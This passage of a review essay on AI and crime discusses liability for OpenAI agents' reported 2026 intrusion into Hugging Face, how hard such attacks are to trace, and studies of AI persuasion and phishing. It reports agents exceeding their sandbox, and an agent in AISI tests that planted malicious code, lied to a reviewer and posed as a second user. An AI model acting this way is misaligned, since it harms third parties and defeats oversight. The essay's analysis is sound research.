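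The same distinction weakens the comparison with the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-replicating program that brought thousands of computers to a halt. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, he had meant only to gauge scale. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although the program had spread without further direction from him. Cohen and colleagues treat the conviction as support for charges over AI agents. But Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, and only the damage was an accident, whereas OpenAI's staff intended an attack inside a sandbox and no access to Hugging Face.

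The authorities have shown little interest in bringing a test case. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* on 24 September that the FBI had announced no investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, wanted to go after people who create models to commit crimes. The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. An executive order of June 2026 tells prosecutors to give priority to hacking with AI, but it cannot change what they have to prove.

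English law, which King and colleagues took as their standard, has a similar weakness. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes harm. Section 3 covers recklessness about damage, but only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised. The liability argument therefore holds up well for computer intrusion, an offence that King and colleagues did not search for. However, the gap comes from the wording of two statutes and does not show that nobody was to blame.

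### Civil suits and a proposed new offence

Civil courts can order a company to pay or to change its conduct without finding it guilty of a crime. A 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Claimants still have to prove their case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group accuses the company of unfair business practices and of breaking the state's laws on data access and fraud. The group wants an injunction against unauthorised access and the practices that led to it. It also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in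 willful blindness". A person's state of mind can therefore matter in a civil case too, if the claim depends on a statute that requires knowledge.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, followed with a civil suit on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the disputed practices. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened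 safeguards.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). This resembles the test of natural and probable consequence, but nobody faces prison here. The nuisance claim concerns what OpenAI knew about its models and safeguards, so Bonta does not have to show that anyone at the company chose Hugging Face as a target.

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to extend both criminal and civil liability through their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would create two new grounds of liability. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions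 and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party and the White House on AI regulation. Bailey also doubts that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

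The rule for developers would be close to what King and colleagues call natural and probable consequence, and it would fit the Hugging Face case much better than the present Act. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and the court would mainly have to decide whether its precautions were reasonable. The words "should have known" also reduce the reward for ignorance that worried Williams, because a developer could not avoid liability just by running no tests. But they would allow a conviction for carelessness, which Williams thinks criminal law has no right to censure.

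## Why is AI crime hard to trace, and how can AI influence victims and offenders?

Even a well-drafted criminal law is of little use if nobody notices the crime or can connect it to an offender. This problem is the review's third factor, monitoring. It overlaps with the fourth, psychology, when an AI agent passes for a person, because the same disguise can hide the agent from a website's moderators and win a victim's trust.

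### Three ways to lose track of an offender

The first difficulty is attribution, or linking an act to the person, company or system behind it. King and colleagues warn that an uncrewed smuggling submarine has no crew who could name its owner, so the owner may escape if the vessel carries no record of who obtained it or if the evidence is lost in the interception. The uncrewed submarines that American police had seized by the time they wrote were remote-controlled, so someone was still steering them, but a vessel that navigates by itself would remove that link too.

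Monitoring also has to be feasible. A social media company can pay experts to examine suspicious accounts, but starting a social bot (a program that runs an account and passes for a person) costs far less than having someone check it. Automated detectors are cheaper, but their developers train and test them on bots that have already been caught. Suppose a detector recognises 95 out of 100 known bots. The company still cannot conclude that it finds 95% of all bots, because the test leaves out those that nobody has caught, which are probably better disguised. Bots can also learn to post when people are awake, and criminals can train a program against a trained malware detector until it writes malware that the detector misses.

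Some offences are hard to detect because they cross from one system to another. In experiments published in 2009, Bilge and colleagues copied people's profiles from one social network to another. These clones deceived other users more effectively than copies within the same network, where two accounts for one person look suspicious. Similarly, a trading program that could also post on social media might learn to praise a share and then sell it at the inflated price. On the stock exchange this would look like an ordinary sale, and on the social network like an ordinary opinion. People have already used bots this way. King and colleagues cite a barely traded company whose shares rose from less than $0.10 to above $20 within weeks while a network of bots spread disinformation about it.

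### Five days without a culprit

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a real-world test of these ideas. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into the company's infrastructure, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its own models were responsible.

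Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 events, and its own AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken people days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used a model it could run on its own computers.

None of this revealed who was responsible. Hugging Face considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It did not mention the possibility of a developer's internal test.

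OpenAI did not know either. In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert drew OpenAI's attention to its agents, though nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

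The attack had left evidence, but neither company could interpret it alone. A server name in an attacker's traffic proves little, since attackers often work through machines they have broken into. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face's chief executive had suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, but points out that suspicion does not establish who was responsible. Meanwhile, a victim may have to decide whether to notify clients, insurers and the police without knowing whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a state or a laboratory.

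The delay could easily have been longer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI chose to come forward, which a criminal gang would not have done. The case also differs from the smuggling submarine, whose owner knows about the crime and hides, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, so nobody could have confessed for several days.

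### Four partial remedies

King and colleagues found four proposals for better monitoring. One is to build detectors using knowledge of a particular crime, because criminals can learn to avoid the signs that general detectors rely on. A detector of company fraud might check whether a firm lacks an audit committee, and a social network might ask users whether they would expect a friend to be in the place that friend's message came from. Such signs have to be worked out separately for each offence.

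Researchers could also simulate markets or social networks to discover what criminal patterns look like. But recognising a pattern does not identify the offender. Traders can spread their orders over many accounts, and King and colleagues quote a warning that manipulative algorithms "may be impossible to detect in practice".

A third proposal is to leave traces in the tools, such as a manufacturer's mark in a submarine's hardware or a watermark in synthetic speech. Adobe put such a watermark into the output of its voice software. These marks only help if criminals use marked tools, and a developer can build a similar tool without the mark.

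The last proposal concerns acts that cross systems. In a scheme by van Lier, one system sends another the information relevant to it, and the second assesses whether something is wrong and reports back. Twitter could tell Facebook about a new profile, Facebook could ask the user with the same name whether the profile is genuine, and Twitter could remove it if it is not. This would require competing companies to share a great deal of data about innocent people. Still, a similar exchange solved the Hugging Face case, where staff at two companies compared credentials, an account and a server name by hand. They did so only after one company had found something to ask about, whereas van Lier's scheme would make the exchange routine.

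### Can a bot pass for a person?

King and colleagues took some comfort in the claim that no social media bot could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through written conversation. They cited a 2012 paper for this claim, which is now out of date.

In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without the persona. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so with the persona the model seemed more human than the real people did. Nearly 500 people took part, and the team also ran a version with 15-minute conversations, according to UC San Diego's summary of the research, *AI Can Seem More Human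 Than Real Humans*.

The persona mattered so much that one could still credit the researchers with the disguise. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of this help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and let it write its own instructions, adding only a rule about answer length. They also held the test in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse in a language with less training data. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few judges, the test could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, but the judges clearly had no reliable method. Those who looked for slang and missing commas were wrong more often than right, while questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked somewhat better.

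These judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, but someone who receives a friendly message online has no such warning. If a machine can pass the Turing test, its conversation no longer reveals what it is, but a website can also check where the account connects from and what else it does.

### The reviewer who did not exist

In July 2026 an AI agent used false identities against real people during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

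Most of the 19 came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though in some runs a faulty prompt also led it to treat the exercise as unsolvable by the intended route.

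SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent wrongly concluded that a real programmer's software would give it access to its target, so it proposed a change to that software with malicious code inside. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the code and warned the programmer. The agent rewrote the change to look harmless, argued with Demir and claimed that the bad code was left over from private testing. Then it joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a satisfied user who had reviewed the change independently.

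Demir did not realise that he was arguing with a machine, and he began to doubt his conclusion when two people seemed to disagree with him. But he ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the programmer rejected it. The persuasion failed because Demir could test the claim without having to decide whom to trust.

The case also shows that monitoring can still succeed when it doesn't depend on recognising a machine by its conversation. GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts after it had created malicious repositories. AISI noticed the activity because data was leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from.

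### Winning a victim's trust

The older experiments in the review needed much less skill. King and colleagues report that social bots exploited 30 to 40% of users in one experiment and, in another, 60% of users who shared a mutual friend with the bot. The bots mainly just sent a friend request. Users who accepted it exposed details that normally only their friends could see, such as a telephone number or location. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much a mutual friend helps.

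King and colleagues cite a phishing experiment as evidence for AI-Crime. In 2016 the data scientists John Seymour and Philip Tully built a program that read a Twitter user's past posts and wrote a message suited to that person's interests, with a link. In a contest with a journalist, the program sent messages to about 800 users, and 275 of them clicked. The journalist sent 129 messages in the same time, and 49 people clicked. The journalist's click rate was slightly higher, but the program got more clicks because it sent messages faster.

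Later AI systems have caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 participants. A fully automated system, which researched each target and wrote the message, got 54% of its recipients to click. Human experts also got 54%, while generic phishing emails got 12%.

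Many frauds depend on a longer conversation rather than a single click. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a particular answer. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for human persuaders who earned a bonus for succeeding. Most participants in the AI group could tell that they were chatting with a machine, so although passing for a person may help a swindler, an AI can evidently mislead people without doing so.

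King and colleagues doubted that a bot could manipulate one person over a long period. They expected that criminals would use bots to find susceptible people but would then help with the conversation themselves. Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested this with romance fraud, in which swindlers build up an online relationship before asking for money. Over a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with a human and with an AI agent, without knowing that one was a machine. They trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample is small, and the participants were not handing over their savings, but the result removes the main reason for the earlier doubt. The researchers also tested popular safety filters on romance fraud conversations, and the filters detected none of them. Much of such a conversation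 is friendly talk, so there is little for a filter to flag until the swindler asks for money.

King and colleagues found no remedy for manipulation proposed in the literature. Demir's test suggests a partial remedy of checking what a stranger asks for and ignoring how human the stranger seems, though this is easier with computer code than with a declaration of love.

### Making a crime seem normal

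The other psychological effect, which King and colleagues call a speculation, is that humanlike machines could make sexual offences seem normal to potential offenders. They discuss the argument that if extreme pornography encourages sexual offences, a robot that simulates rape must do so too. To counter it, they cite Ferguson and Hartley, who reviewed the research and concluded that one should discard the hypothesis that pornography contributes to sexual assault.

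That evidence weakens the argument but does not settle the question, because a robot that responds to its user could have an effect that pornography does not. King and colleagues accept Danaher's view that such robots might increase offences, reduce them or make no difference. Despite this uncertainty, they report two remedies: legislators could restrict humanlike machines, or designers could make the machines object to abuse. These remedies conflict, because the second relies on the humanlike machines that the first would restrict.

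In a later English case, a chatbot encouraged the offender. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In October 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years for offences including one under the Treason Act.

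The messages show that a chatbot can express approval of a planned crime, but it is much less clear that this one caused the attempt. Chail was lonely and had become psychotic. He had also applied for posts with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family, and he began talking to Sarai only in the month of the attack. The judge found that he had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Sarai may have strengthened his resolve but did not give him the idea. The case also provides little evidence about robots that simulate offences, since Chail told a chatbot about a real plan and received praise for it.

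### Leaving the dirty work to a machine

AI could also make crime easier for offenders by putting distance between them and the act. King and colleagues raise this in their discussion of torture but do not list it under psychology. They draw on McAllister, who argues that people who deploy an AI interrogator could detach themselves emotionally and physically, because they would not have to inflict the pain or watch it. A prisoner who knows that the machine feels no pity might also give in sooner, which would make AI interrogation more tempting.

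Nils Köbis and colleagues tested the general idea with small lies, though nobody can test it with torture. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw the roll of a die and earned more if they reported a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Others had a program report for them. About three quarters of these people were honest if they had to write explicit rules for the program, such as which number to report when the die showed a one. About half were honest if they chose the examples from which it learned, and between 12% and 16% were honest if they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

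All three groups used a machine, so the machine alone does not explain this pattern. People cheated most when they could get the lie without explicitly asking for it. In further studies, participants gave written instructions to either a person or a language model. They did not always ask the model for more cheating than they asked of a person, but the models were far more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat fully. An offender who delegates to a machine may therefore feel less like a liar and is less likely to be refused.

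These were lies about small sums with no visible victim, so they cannot show that distance would make torture easier. They are closer to the case of a trading firm that tells its program to maximise profit and does not ask how. Köbis and colleagues found that explicit, task-specific prohibitions made the models cheat less but usually did not stop the cheating entirely. Their first result suggests another safeguard, making people state what they want the program to do. This would restore some of the discomfort of lying and leave a record of intent for a court, but it would also limit some of the program's freedom to find its own methods, which is what makes a learning program useful.
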